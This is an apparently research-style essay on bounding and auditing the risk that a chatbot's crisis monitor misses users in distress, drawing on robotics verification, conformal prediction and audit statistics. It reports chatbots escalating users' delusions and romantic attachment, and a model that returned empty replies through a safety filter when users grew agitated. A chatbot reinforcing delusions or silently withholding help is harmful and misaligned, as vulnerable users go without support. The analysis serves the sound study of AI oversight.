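The planner uses the ratio of 7.4 for how much a companionable reply affects the user, but the ratio's published source measures the user's effect on the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages.

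*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimates something closer to the right quantity. Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and estimated how each delusional message changed the odds of later ones. A delusional message from the chatbot raised the odds that the user would endorse a delusion by a factor of up to about 3.5. Replacing 7.4 with 3.5 would make the chance of moving up a stage after a companionable reply about 18% instead of 44%. The new factor still concerns delusions rather than dependence, and Mehta and colleagues stress that a pattern over time does not prove cause.

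Their study does support the planner's central premise that the chatbot's replies affect the user. A model in which the chatbot and the user influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot merely echoes the user.

The recovery rate of one in eight comes from the same study. The chatbot's estimated influence on the user stayed correlated with its own earlier level for eight messages, and Picano and Niyato took this as the time a user needs to recover under a neutral reply. The length of the correlation depends partly on how much data the researchers had and how often the chatbot sent new delusional messages. The influence of a single message halved in less than one turn, whereas a one-in-eight chance of recovery per turn leaves half of users at the same stage after about five turns. The slower rate makes simulated users harder to protect, so any error may be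 on the cautious side. But neither number measures how long a person takes to stop depending on a chatbot.

### From a chosen strategy to a written reply

The simulation also assumes that the language model carries out the chosen strategy. *Sampling Safe Futures* gives sample replies to a user who writes that the chatbot is the only one who understands them. The reply meant to challenge the user's claims instead recommends talking to a close friend or relative, much like the reply meant to redirect the user to other people. Even the task-oriented reply suggests finding a supportive friend. The planner assigns quite different risks to these three replies, though a user would hardly notice a difference between them.

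A chatbot may also be slow to change its behavior. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, a chatbot that sent delusional messages became more likely to send others, and this effect lasted about three times as long as the chatbot's influence on the user. An instruction to stop reinforcing companionship might therefore take several turns to work fully, but the planner's calculation assumes that it works immediately.

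### What data from real users would add

The simulation differs most from real dependence in its timescale. A simulated user can go from asking for restaurant tips to replacing human relationships in four turns. Moore and colleagues describe users who exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months. Even for someone who sends 10,000 messages, the certificate covers only the next eight turns. If dependence develops slowly, the risk over any eight turns will be tiny and almost every reply will pass, including those that cause dependence over a year. A designer could redefine a turn as a day or a week, but would then need new values for every rate.

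Picano and Niyato propose estimating those rates from conversations in which both the strategy and the user's stage are known, by counting how often each reply precedes each change of stage. Researchers would have to follow users for months to collect such data. Self-reports would not be enough because people may not notice their own growing dependence, so the researchers would also want usage records or reports from friends.

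The amount of data needed is large but not unreasonable. Measuring a 6% rate to within 1.5 percentage points takes about 1,000 independent observations. That margin is 25% of the rate, the same relative margin that separates the candidates from the central model. Estimating the rate separately for each combination of five kinds of reply and four stages would take about 20,000 observations, and more if observations from the same user resemble each other.

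Counting how often escalation follows each reply could still mislead, because chatbots send protective replies mostly to users who already seem to be in trouble. Escalation could therefore follow those replies more often even if they help. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly choosing among acceptable replies, such as staying on the task or suggesting that the user talk to a friend. Mehta and colleagues rule out experiments that would provoke delusions as unethical, but comparing two harmless replies does not raise the same problem.

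The most valuable result would show whether the fallback works with real users. Picano and Niyato assume that users can return to a lower stage after protective replies, but they acknowledge that this is an empirical question and they test it only in simulation. If people who have reached stage 3 rarely come back when a chatbot redirects them, the six turns of fallback at the end of every plan provide much less safety than the certificate requires.

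## Allowing for errors in a learned observation model

Picano and Niyato allow for error by testing every plan against three candidate models of the user, but their certificate guarantees nothing if all three are wrong. A designer can instead start from one learned model, state how wrong it might be, and work out how much that error could add to the computed risk. For long conversations, the added risk is often discouragingly large.

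### How a small error per turn adds up

The usual measure of error is the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If a learned model predicts that a classifier will flag 90% of messages from people in crisis, and the true share is 89%, the distance is one percentage point. Let ε be the largest such distance across all hidden states.

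Suppose the designer has computed a risk of at most δ over T turns, and everything except the observation model is right. Imagine two copies of one conversation that start in the same state. The text follows the learned model in one copy and the true model in the other. Because the models are at most ε apart, it is possible to pair the random draws so that on each turn the copies receive the same text with probability at least 1 − ε. While the texts match, the monitor holds the same belief and takes the same action in both copies, and the user's state changes in the same way. The outcomes can differ only if the texts differ on at least one turn. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most Tε, so

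true risk ≤ δ + T × ε

With δ at 5%, ε at 1% and 30 turns, the provable bound is 5% + 30 × 1% = 35%. A slightly more careful calculation replaces the 30 points with 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 points, which lowers the bound to 31%. By the same reasoning, an error of η per turn in the transition probabilities would add T × η to the simple bound. The table shows the simple bound when the computed risk is 5%.

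| Error per turn (ε) | 10 turns | 30 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.1% | 5.3% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% | 15% | 35% | No useful bound |

The designer should measure ε on whatever the monitor uses. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a user's next message, so a model of raw text will be far from the truth, but a model of a classifier's two outputs can be quite close. Even then, estimating a 90% flag rate to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 independent labelled messages from people in crisis. Limiting the added risk over 30 turns to one point would require knowing the rate to within 0.033 points, which takes about three million messages.

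The error must also stay below ε given everything the user has already written. In the earlier "killing me" example, 5% of users who were not distressed used the phrase in every message, and the rest never did. A model that gives the phrase a 5% chance in each of their messages is exactly right about any single message taken alone. But once a user has written the phrase, the true probability of seeing it again is 100%, so the model is off by 95 points. Averaged over all users who are not distressed, the error is 9.5 points per turn from the second message onwards.

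### Why the worst case may be too pessimistic

*Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2023) gives a tighter version of the bound. It studies planners that save time by replacing a slow observation model with a faster one, and shows that this changes the expected reward at a future turn by at most the maximum reward times the sum of the expected distances between the two models. If harm counts as a "reward" of 1, collected at the end, this becomes a bound on risk. The bound equals Tε when the distance is ε everywhere, but it is much smaller when the large errors occur in states that users rarely enter.

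Suppose the learned model is off by 10 percentage points for people in crisis and by 0.1 points for everyone else, and 1% of turns involve a crisis. The expected error is about 0.2 points per turn, so 30 turns add 6 points to the risk. Using the largest error for every turn would add 300 points, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 100%. Averaging the error doesn't help if the designer promises a low miss rate among users in crisis, because the model is off by 10 points on every turn for someone who is in crisis throughout the conversation.

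The bound is also pessimistic because it treats every difference in the text as harmful. Many differences would not change the monitor's action, and many wrong actions do no harm. Some errors make the monitor more cautious than it needs to be. But a designer can't rule out the worst case. Suppose people in crisis use a certain farewell phrase on 1% of turns, the learned model treats it as harmless, and harm follows whenever the monitor ignores it. This one error causes harm in 26% of 30-turn conversations, almost as much as the bound allows.

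### Error rates inside a Markov model

Engineers who build robots with learned vision have the same problem. A neural network estimates the robot's position from a camera image, and the engineers have measured only how often the estimate is wrong.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. They ran its network, TaxiNet, on 11,108 images for which they knew the aircraft's true position. They counted how often the network gave each answer in each true state and recorded the counts in a confusion matrix. The matrix for the aircraft's heading, converted to percentages, is as follows.

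| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Each row is the observation model for one state. The researchers combined these rows with a model of the controller and the aircraft's movements to get a Markov chain, then used a program called PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far. They also added a check that rejected 18% of images as likely to mislead the network. Heading accuracy on the remaining images rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated probability of an accident fell.

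A monitor's designer could build the same kind of table, with "in crisis" and "not in crisis" as rows and the classifier's outputs as columns, and use it to calculate the risk of a whole conversation. But this calculation treats measured percentages as exact. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, but the true error rate could still be as high as 0.14%. If a designer had only 60 messages from people in crisis, an error that never appeared among them could still have a true rate of 5%. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final probability, but they left out errors that never appeared in their data and could compute no more than four steps within a two-hour limit.

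Pooling all the images can also mislead. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that TaxiNet estimates heading correctly in 91% of images taken in bright light and 54% of those taken in the dark. They build a separate matrix for each condition and derive a bound that holds for any order of conditions. For text, the conditions might be the user's language or age group. Someone has to identify each condition in advance and collect labelled cases for it, and a monitor may be unable to tell which condition applies.

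### Intervals that err on the safe side

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each measured percentage with a conservative interval. Their example is a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each one. With 20 bins, they allow each interval an error probability of α/20, so by the union bound all 20 are correct with probability at least 1 − α. They then widen every interval, because detection is easier at the near end of a bin than at the far end. To estimate how much to widen it, they fit a smooth curve to the whole dataset and measure how far it rises within the bin. Finally, they use PRISM to find the lowest probability of safety for any values within the intervals.

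The researchers tested this in a driving simulator. They collected 181,000 labelled images from 500 trips, then ran 500 separate braking tests, of which 330 ended in a crash. Their method's range of safety probabilities contained the measured probability at every bin width they tried. A model that used the plain percentages from the same labels did not do this at any width. Intervals without the final widening were reliable only for small bins.

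The same steps show how much weaker a monitor's guarantee might be than its measured error rate suggests. Suppose there are four hidden states, and a classifier flags 160 of 200 messages from people in crisis. For 95% confidence across all four states, the interval for this flag rate runs from about 72% to 87%. But crises vary in severity, and if the flag rate differs by 20 points between the mildest and the most severe, the interval widens to 52–100%. The designer can then defend only an upper bound of 48% on the miss rate, although the measured rate was 20%.

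The proof assumes that the widening is at least as large as the true variation within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues found that this was mostly true in their tests. The interval formula also requires independent cases, but successive frames from one trip look much alike. Thirty messages from one user would have the same problem, so a designer might do better to count them as a single case.

### Guarantees with two levels

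A guarantee of this kind bounds the risk for future users by δ, with confidence 1 − α over the draw of the calibration data. The confidence level is needed because a sample that happened to contain unusually easy cases would make the classifier look better than it is.

Ordinary conformal prediction averages over both kinds of chance. With 99 held-out cases and a coverage target of 90%, coverage averaged over all possible samples is at least 90%. But a company has only one sample, and about 6% of samples give true coverage below 85%. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, the designer should set the threshold at the 95th lowest score instead of the 90th.

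In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrate a walking robot's obstacle detector on a sample of rooms so that it has at most a 15% chance of missing part of an obstacle in a new room. This limit holds for 99% of the samples they might have used.

"At most 5% risk with 95% confidence" means that the risk is at most 5% for at least 95% of the samples that could have been drawn. The 95% refers to samples, so it doesn't mean that 95% of users are safe. For the other 5% of samples, the guarantee puts no limit on the risk, so the chance of harm averaged over all samples could be as high as 0.95 × 5% + 5%, or 9.75%. The confidence level accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for errors in the labels.

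### Shields that consider several states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in a conformal set of possible states. If a user writes "I'm just tired of everything", the set might contain "tired", "depressed" and "suicidal". The monitor could ask a question, which is acceptable in all three states, but it could not stay silent, because the user might be suicidal, or call a relative, because the user might only be tired.

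An action is allowed in a state if the agent can then continue in a way that keeps the risk over the next few steps at or below λ. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if an agent always knows its true state, starts out safe and always has an allowed action, its total risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With λ at 5%, this bound is 78.5% over 30 steps, the same total risk that a bound renewed each turn can reach over 30 independent turns.

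They have no such proof for an agent that must estimate its state, because their calibration images come from an agent that chose actions at random without a shield, and a shielded agent ends up in different places. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leave it to future work to show whether this restores the guarantee.

The team tested the shield on a simulated taxiing robot, using 5,500 images of known position. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or more made failures rarer but the sets larger, which often left the robot stuck with no allowed action. At 95% coverage, it got stuck less often. It also completed more runs than a robot whose shield relied on a single estimate, although that robot always had an allowed action. A monitor could avoid getting stuck if asking the user a question were acceptable in every emotional state, but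 with large sets it would question nearly everyone.

### Extra margin for a wrong estimate

A control barrier function gives each state a number h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The controller may take only actions that keep h from falling too fast, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapt this to a system that only has an estimate of its state, with an error of at most e. They require an extra margin of

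e × (c₁ + c₂ × size of the action)

where c₁ and c₂ depend on how quickly the system's behaviour changes from one state to the next. Stronger actions need more margin, because acting forcefully on a wrong estimate is more dangerous. A monitor's designer would probably want the same property, with a call to a relative requiring more certainty than a banner.

A simulated Segway had to keep its tilt within limits. When its tilt reading was off by a constant 0.2, an ordinary controller let it leave the safe range, while the adapted controller kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled examples estimated the tilt from camera images.

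Two of the method's requirements are hard to meet with text. First, the method needs a limit on the error in every case, and Dean and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning research mostly studies average errors. Second, it assumes that each image could have come from only one state. This is plausible for a Segway in front of a fixed camera, but a tired user and a suicidal one can type the same sentence, so no estimator can be close to the truth for both.

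### What could replace the true position

All of these methods need cases where the engineers know the true state. The table lists what the engineers recorded and the nearest substitute I expect a monitor's designer to find.

| Method | True state recorded | Nearest substitute for a feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | Position and heading of the aircraft | The user's answer to one fixed question |
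| Interval model | Distance to the obstacle | A score on a distress questionnaire |
| Conformal shield | Position and angle of the robot | A self-report using the same list of states as the shield |
| Barrier function | Tilt, measured by a second, noisy sensor | Repeated self-reports, treated as noisy readings |

The Segway's second sensor is the most encouraging precedent because it shows that labels can be imperfect. But its errors were random and centred on zero, so they tended to cancel out over many readings. People who hide suicidal thoughts all err in the same direction, so more data would only narrow the designer's interval around the wrong value.

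Collecting the labels also disturbs the user. Recording a robot's position with every image doesn't affect how it drives, but asking a user about suicidal thoughts after every message would change the conversation and, quite possibly, the user's state. The practical alternative is to ask once at the end, which yields one label for a 30-turn conversation and leaves the state at each earlier turn unknown.

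### When different models fit the same text

Text alone can't always determine the transition and observation models, even when a designer fits them to a large number of unlabeled conversations. Suppose 100 users in crisis are all writing alarming messages. The monitor shows them a banner, and from then on 50 of them write only calm messages.

In a recovery model, the banner ended the crisis for those 50 people, and people in crisis always write alarming messages. In a concealment model, nobody recovered, and those 50 people learned from the banner to write exactly as contented users do. Both models assign the same probability to every possible conversation, so collecting more conversations would not help the designer choose between them. But the monitor's miss rate after the banner is 0% in the recovery model and 50% in the concealment model.

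Text alone also doesn't determine what each inferred state represents. An algorithm might find that users fall into two groups with different vocabularies, but outside information is needed to establish whether one group is distressed or is writing crime novels.

Robotics engineers rarely face this ambiguity because they can measure where the robot is. To resolve it, a monitor's designer would have to follow up with the users who went quiet, through confidential interviews or later health records. Until then, the cautious course is to keep both models and use whichever gives the higher risk.

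### When interventions change the text

The banner example also shows closed-loop shift, in which a monitor's own interventions change the data it receives. The designer calibrates on conversations from before the launch, but users then react to the monitor, so the calibration no longer applies.

Dixit and colleagues describe the same effect in robots. A detector calibrated on the views from one route may fail on another, and recalibrating the detector changes the route. They therefore calibrate for the worst case over all positions, which they approximate with a large fixed sample. In each of about 400 rooms with known obstacles, they find how far they must enlarge the detector's boxes to cover every obstacle from every sampled position. They then choose an enlargement that is sufficient in enough of the rooms. Since it works from anywhere in those rooms, it works for any route the planner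 chooses there.

The worst-case method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres, while a method that averaged over positions enlarged them by 0.02 metres. On a real four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of chairs, the worst-case method avoided collisions in 90% of trials. The averaging method led to collisions in half of the trials and misclassified part of an obstacle as free space in all of them.

For a monitor, the equivalent would be a worst case over every conversation that any series of interventions could produce. With four possible interventions at each of 30 turns, there are more than a billion billion series. Engineers can photograph one room from hundreds of positions, but they can observe only one version of each user's conversation. Dixit and colleagues also assume that obstacles stay still, whereas users may well change what they write when a monitor responds.

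Work on robots among pedestrians comes closer. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which a new driving policy changes how a pedestrian walks, which changes the safe distance, which changes the policy again. It updates the policy in steps and uses a conformal method that tolerates a limited shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that methods of this kind limit how much an update can change the non-conformity scores. For example, if an update can raise a score by at most 0.05, the designer can raise a threshold of 0.85 to 0.90 and keep the coverage. To apply this to a monitor, the designer would need to run an experiment to measure how much users' writing changes when banners become more common.

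Repeated recalibration may also work. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) gives conditions under which the process settles. Roughly, each round must change how users write less than the previous round did. If the first recalibration leads 8% of users to write differently and each later one affects half as many, the total never exceeds 16%. The process could still settle at a bad point, where the classifier is well calibrated for what users write but most people in crisis have stopped writing about it.

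According to the 2026 overview, some of these methods guarantee only that the process converges, or that the error rate is controlled on average over the long run. A long-run average miss rate of 5% would allow the monitor to miss 20% of crises in one month, as long as the rate was low enough in other months.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) take the opposite approach in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*. They bound the perception error near the training data and design the controller to keep the system close to that data. A company could do something similar by changing its interventions slowly and collecting new labels at each stage. This seems the most practical of these options, though it restricts the monitor to interventions whose effects on users the company has already observed.

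### When the planner picks the lowest estimate

Errors in the model do more damage when a planner chooses among several replies. Suppose five replies all have a true risk of 6%, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the five averages about 3.7%. A planner that picks the reply with the lowest estimate therefore tends to choose one whose risk it has underestimated.

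None of the five replies meets a 5% limit. Each has a 31% chance of appearing to meet it, and the chance that at least one appears to is 84%. The monitor will therefore usually send a reply that breaks the limit when it should have used its fallback. With 25 replies, the lowest estimate averages about 2.1%, and at least one reply will almost certainly appear to meet the limit.

The planner also tends to favour replies that have been studied little. Suppose a familiar reply has a true risk of 4% with an error of 0.5 percentage points, and a novel reply has a true risk of 8% with an error of 4 points. The novel reply will look safer about 16% of the time. If the errors are shared instead of independent, choosing the lowest estimate adds no bias, but one mistake in the model can make every reply look safer than it is.

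One remedy is to set a stricter limit for the estimates. To keep the chance of a false pass among five replies below 5%, the designer can allow each reply a 1% chance. If the limit is 5% and the errors are 2 points, an estimate would then have to be below 0.35% to pass, which might rule out almost every reply. With errors of 0.5 points, 3.8% would be low enough. More data reduces the errors, so it also lets the monitor pass more replies.

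Another remedy is to choose a reply with one estimate and test it with a fresh estimate. In the example, the fresh estimate averages 6%, and the chance of a false pass drops from 84% to 31%. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this to train an emotional-support chatbot. One network picks the best strategy and a reference copy estimates that strategy's value, which reduces overestimation. Because the two networks are related, they probably share some errors, so this protects less than an independent estimate would.

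### Whether to publish the number

Zhong and colleagues penalise their chatbot in training if it fails to choose a safety strategy for a high-risk user, but they explicitly do not claim "a strict safety guarantee". Three experts, not the users, supplied the risk labels. Other designers who have proved a bound might reasonably ask why they should not state it.

The argument for publishing a bound that depends on an imperfect model is that designers can use it to compare two planners under the same assumptions, and they have to state those assumptions, so others can criticise them. In the taxiway study, the confusion matrix showed that the network was much worse at recognising right headings than left ones, so the developers knew what data to collect next. A designer who had to state a concealment rate for a crisis monitor would learn something similar, even if the first value were a guess.

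Comparisons between planners can also mislead, because a planner may do well under one model only because of that model's errors. Asking a user about suicidal thoughts satisfied a 5% limit when 80% of people in crisis answered honestly, but exceeded it when 30% did. Designers should therefore repeat a comparison under a range of plausible models and rely on it only if the ranking stays the same.

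The argument against publishing a figure such as "at most 5%" is that parents will read it as a fact about their children. The braking study shows that even engineers can be misled, since the model with plain percentages gave precise answers that were wrong at every bin width, even though every image had a true label. Nobody can put a figure on ε for a monitor that lacks first-party labels, and without that figure the only provable limit on the real risk is 100%.

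The objection seems decisive for anything a company tells users, parents or regulators. Within a design team, a model-based 5% is a useful working figure if the assumed model is stated beside it. Before giving a percentage to anyone outside the team, the company should compare the model with users' own reports. Until then, it would do better to describe only what the monitor does.

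## Checking whether the stated level holds in use

Before a company publishes a percentage, it has to compare its monitor's record with what real users were going through. This comparison is an audit, and it has five steps:

1. Write down the bad event, the population and the period before looking at any results.
2. Draw a sample of users that includes people the monitor did not flag.
3. Label each user in the sample without knowing what the monitor did.
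4. Compute the miss rate, with an upper limit that allows for chance.
5. Repeat the calculation for each group of users that the promise covers.

The order matters because anyone who has seen the results can choose the denominator that gives the best rate, and the rates in the Ash audit varied widely with that choice. The population also has to be real users. OpenAI scored GPT-5 as compliant in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It had chosen conversations that models were likely to get wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

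If reviewers read only flagged conversations, they can count false alarms but cannot find misses. In medicine this is called verification bias. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, explain that the result of a diagnostic test can affect whether a patient gets a definitive examination, such as a biopsy. Doctors then learn little about the patients whom the test wrongly cleared.

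For the third step, the best label is usually the user's own answer to a fixed question, because reviewers overlook some people in crisis.

### How many true cases an audit needs

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of users in crisis. The chance that it misses none of 59 such users is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An auditor who checks 59 true cases and finds no misses can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 5%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, the auditor needs 299 cases without a miss.

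Finding these cases takes the most work. If 0.15% of users are in crisis, a random sample needs about 39,000 users to include 59 cases and about 199,000 to include 299. At five minutes per user, labelling would take 3,300 hours for the smaller sample and 16,600 for the larger.

A sample of 59 is also too small to pass a good monitor reliably, because a single miss fails the audit. The table shows larger audits that support the same 5% limit while allowing some misses. The last column gives the chance that a monitor with a true miss rate of 2% would pass.

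| Misses allowed | True cases needed | Users to label at a 0.15% base rate | Chance that a 2% monitor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 39,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 62,000 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 83,000 | 55% |
| 6 | 234 | 156,000 | 81% |

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that, in general, the number of labels needed to measure recall to a given precision is inversely proportional to the base rate, so halving the base rate doubles the number of labels. A modest sample is enough to measure overall accuracy precisely, but a monitor that never intervenes would also have high accuracy when the base rate is low.

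Reporting by group requires a larger sample. If teenagers make up 5% of users and have the same base rate as everyone else, a random sample of all users would need about 787,000 people to include 59 teenagers in crisis. The auditor should sample teenagers separately.

Mistakes in the labels distort the results more when the state is rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the apparent violations are false.

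The same error rate would make the audit of 39,000 users unreliable. The labeller would mark the 59 people in crisis and about 39 who were fine. Even a perfect monitor would not flag those 39, so the auditor would report a miss rate of about 40%. The simplest remedy is to have clinicians recheck every positive label, which is only about 98 cases.

Dobi and colleagues also give a formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, that adjusts the total:

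true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of negatives that the labeller wrongly marks as positive, and r is the share of positives that the labeller finds. An auditor could cancel the 39 false misses by applying the correction to the unflagged users alone, but this depends on knowing f very accurately. An auditor who believed f was 0.05% would still report about 20 misses by a perfect monitor.

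### Sampling where misses are likely

Weighted sampling reduces the number of labels an auditor needs. The auditor gives likely cases a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this by counting each selected user in inverse proportion to that chance, so a user with a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100 users. In Pinterest's system, an item's sampling weight is its number of views multiplied by the sum of a risk score and a small constant. This method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as weighting by views alone, for the same number of labels.

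Sampling more flagged users does little to improve an estimate of the miss rate. The monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flagged 11,335 of a million users and missed 150 of the 1,500 in crisis. An auditor who labels 1,000 flagged users and 10,000 unflagged users can expect to find about 119 crises among the flagged users but only one or two among the unflagged. Each crisis found among the unflagged users stands for about 99 users. The true miss rate is 10%, but the estimate would be 0% if the auditor found no crises among the unflagged users, 7% with one and 13% with two. The chance of finding none is 22%.

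An auditor can use a second score to choose which unflagged users to label. Suppose a larger, slower model ranks these users, and its top 10,000 include 120 of the 150 missed users. The auditor labels 2,000 of the top 10,000 and 8,000 of the rest. The sample then includes about 24 missed users from the top group, each representing five, which gives an estimated miss rate of 8%.

The other 30 missed users are scattered among nearly a million people. The sample has a 22% chance of including at least one of them. A single one would represent about 122 users and raise the estimate from 8% to 15%. Discarding such a case as an outlier would remove the only evidence about crises that neither model noticed.

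Concentrating the sample too heavily makes this worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than weighting by views alone, but weighting by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. The weight also needs its small constant. Without it, the sampler would almost never select people with scores near zero, and the audit would depend on the second model having no blind spots.

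When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less informative, the interval became 63% wider but the estimate stayed accurate. Marchant and Rubinstein update the selection probabilities after each batch of labels, so the auditor doesn't have to start with a good score.

### From recognising a crisis to helping

A user can still go without help after the monitor correctly identifies their emotional state. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often language models recognise a crisis and then fail to do what clinicians would want. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also listed what a good reply should do, usually by rewriting a list drafted by a model. The researchers ran each of 25 models three times on every conversation, and a panel of three language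 models judged the final replies.

In 36,337 of the resulting conversations, the model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of those (35.3%), it missed at least one resource action that the clinicians specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. Even the best-scoring model did this in 15.9% of the crises it recognised.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete cases and found that the model still named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% of them. It offered no route to human help in only 5.5%, and none adequate to the risk in 8%. The scoring also covered only the last reply, and in 21% of the multi-turn cases the model had mentioned a route in an earlier reply but not in the last one.

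The chance that a user in crisis gets help is the recognition rate multiplied by the rate of action among recognised cases, so

end-to-end miss rate = 1 − (recognition rate × action rate)

With a recognition rate of 95% and an action rate of 90%, the end-to-end miss rate is 14.5%. The table keeps the 95% recognition rate and uses action rates from DistressBench under three definitions of a failure to act.

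| What counts as a failure to act | Share of recognised crises | End-to-end miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any specified resource action missing | 35.3% | 38.5% |
| No adequate route to human help | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| No route to human help at all | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The definition changes the result more than fivefold, so the auditor has to settle on one first. The result also exceeds a 5% limit in all three rows, because unrecognised crises alone reach that limit. A designer who promises an end-to-end limit of 5% has to divide it between the two stages, for example by missing at most 3% of crises and failing to act on at most 2% of those recognised.

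An automatic banner avoids most of the second kind of failure, because the software shows the same helpline every time. The problem is more serious when the system intervenes by changing its reply. One model in the study returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user grew more agitated and 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. An audit that checked only whether the system had reacted to a risky message might count these empty replies as successes.

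DistressBench is a limited guide to real use. Its conversations are simulated and in English, and most of the longer ones have only three user messages. Longer replies tended to score higher, perhaps because they have more room to meet the criteria. The researchers found little evidence that a model's score matches clinicians' overall view of whether a reply is adequate.

### How far clinicians agree about replies

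To audit the action stage, someone must judge the replies. Three clinicians independently labelled a sample for Rein and colleagues and agreed on 83.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.64. Agreement was 89.5% on whether a reply gave the right resources but only 75.1% on whether it recognised the user's distress. The 71–77% agreement in OpenAI's review was on whole replies.

The low agreement on recognition seems to come from unclear guidelines. Agreement was no better when the user stated the distress openly. Rein and colleagues suspect that some clinicians wanted the reply to name the crisis, while others accepted a reply that acted on it without naming it, and the guidelines didn't specify which was right.

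Such disagreement limits the level an audit can support. Suppose 59 users in crisis all received good replies, but reviewers wrongly marked 5% of the replies as failures. The auditor would record about three failures, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 13% instead of 5%. Reviewers should make fewer of these errors on questions about content, such as whether the reply gives a working helpline number for the user's country, than on whether the reply is adequate.

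Reviewers also have trouble locating the moment when a conversation went wrong. When the same clinicians rated the safety of 492 individual replies, their agreement was hardly better than chance (kappa of about 0.03), and Rein and colleagues discarded the ratings. A designer who promises a limit on risk at every turn may therefore be unable to check it reliably with reviewers.

### When the monitor's accuracy drifts

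An audit covers only the period in which the auditor collected the data. Afterwards users find new ways of expressing themselves, the company updates its models, and the monitor's own interventions change what people write. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, is a method for correcting a system as conditions change. It works on prediction sets and adjusts the error level that determines how large they are:

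new level = old level + γ × (target − error)

The error is 1 if the last set left out the true label and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the level changes. A lower level produces larger sets.

Suppose the target is 5%, γ is 0.005 and the monitor acts whenever "crisis" is in the set. We apply the rule only to users in crisis, so each error is a missed crisis. After a miss, the level falls by 0.475 percentage points and the monitor becomes more cautious. After a success, it rises by 0.025 points, so 19 successes cancel one miss. If misses become more common, the level keeps falling until they are rare again.

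Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error approaches the target no matter how the data change. With these settings and a starting level of 5%, the average error differs from the target by at most 191 ÷ T after T outcomes, so guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point takes 19,100 outcomes. They tested the method on the volatility of share prices, where the true answer arrives every day. Its coverage stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

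*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a bound on errors over shorter periods without requiring the designer to know in advance how large the changes will be. But both methods are updated using true outcomes, which a chatbot company rarely gets. Finding 19,100 users in crisis at a base rate of 0.15% would require establishing the true state of 12.7 million people.

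It would be dangerous for the company to record an error of 0 whenever it heard nothing more. The formula would show no errors while the level climbed from 5% to 30% after 1,000 users in crisis. After 3,800, the level would reach 100% and the monitor would stop acting altogether.

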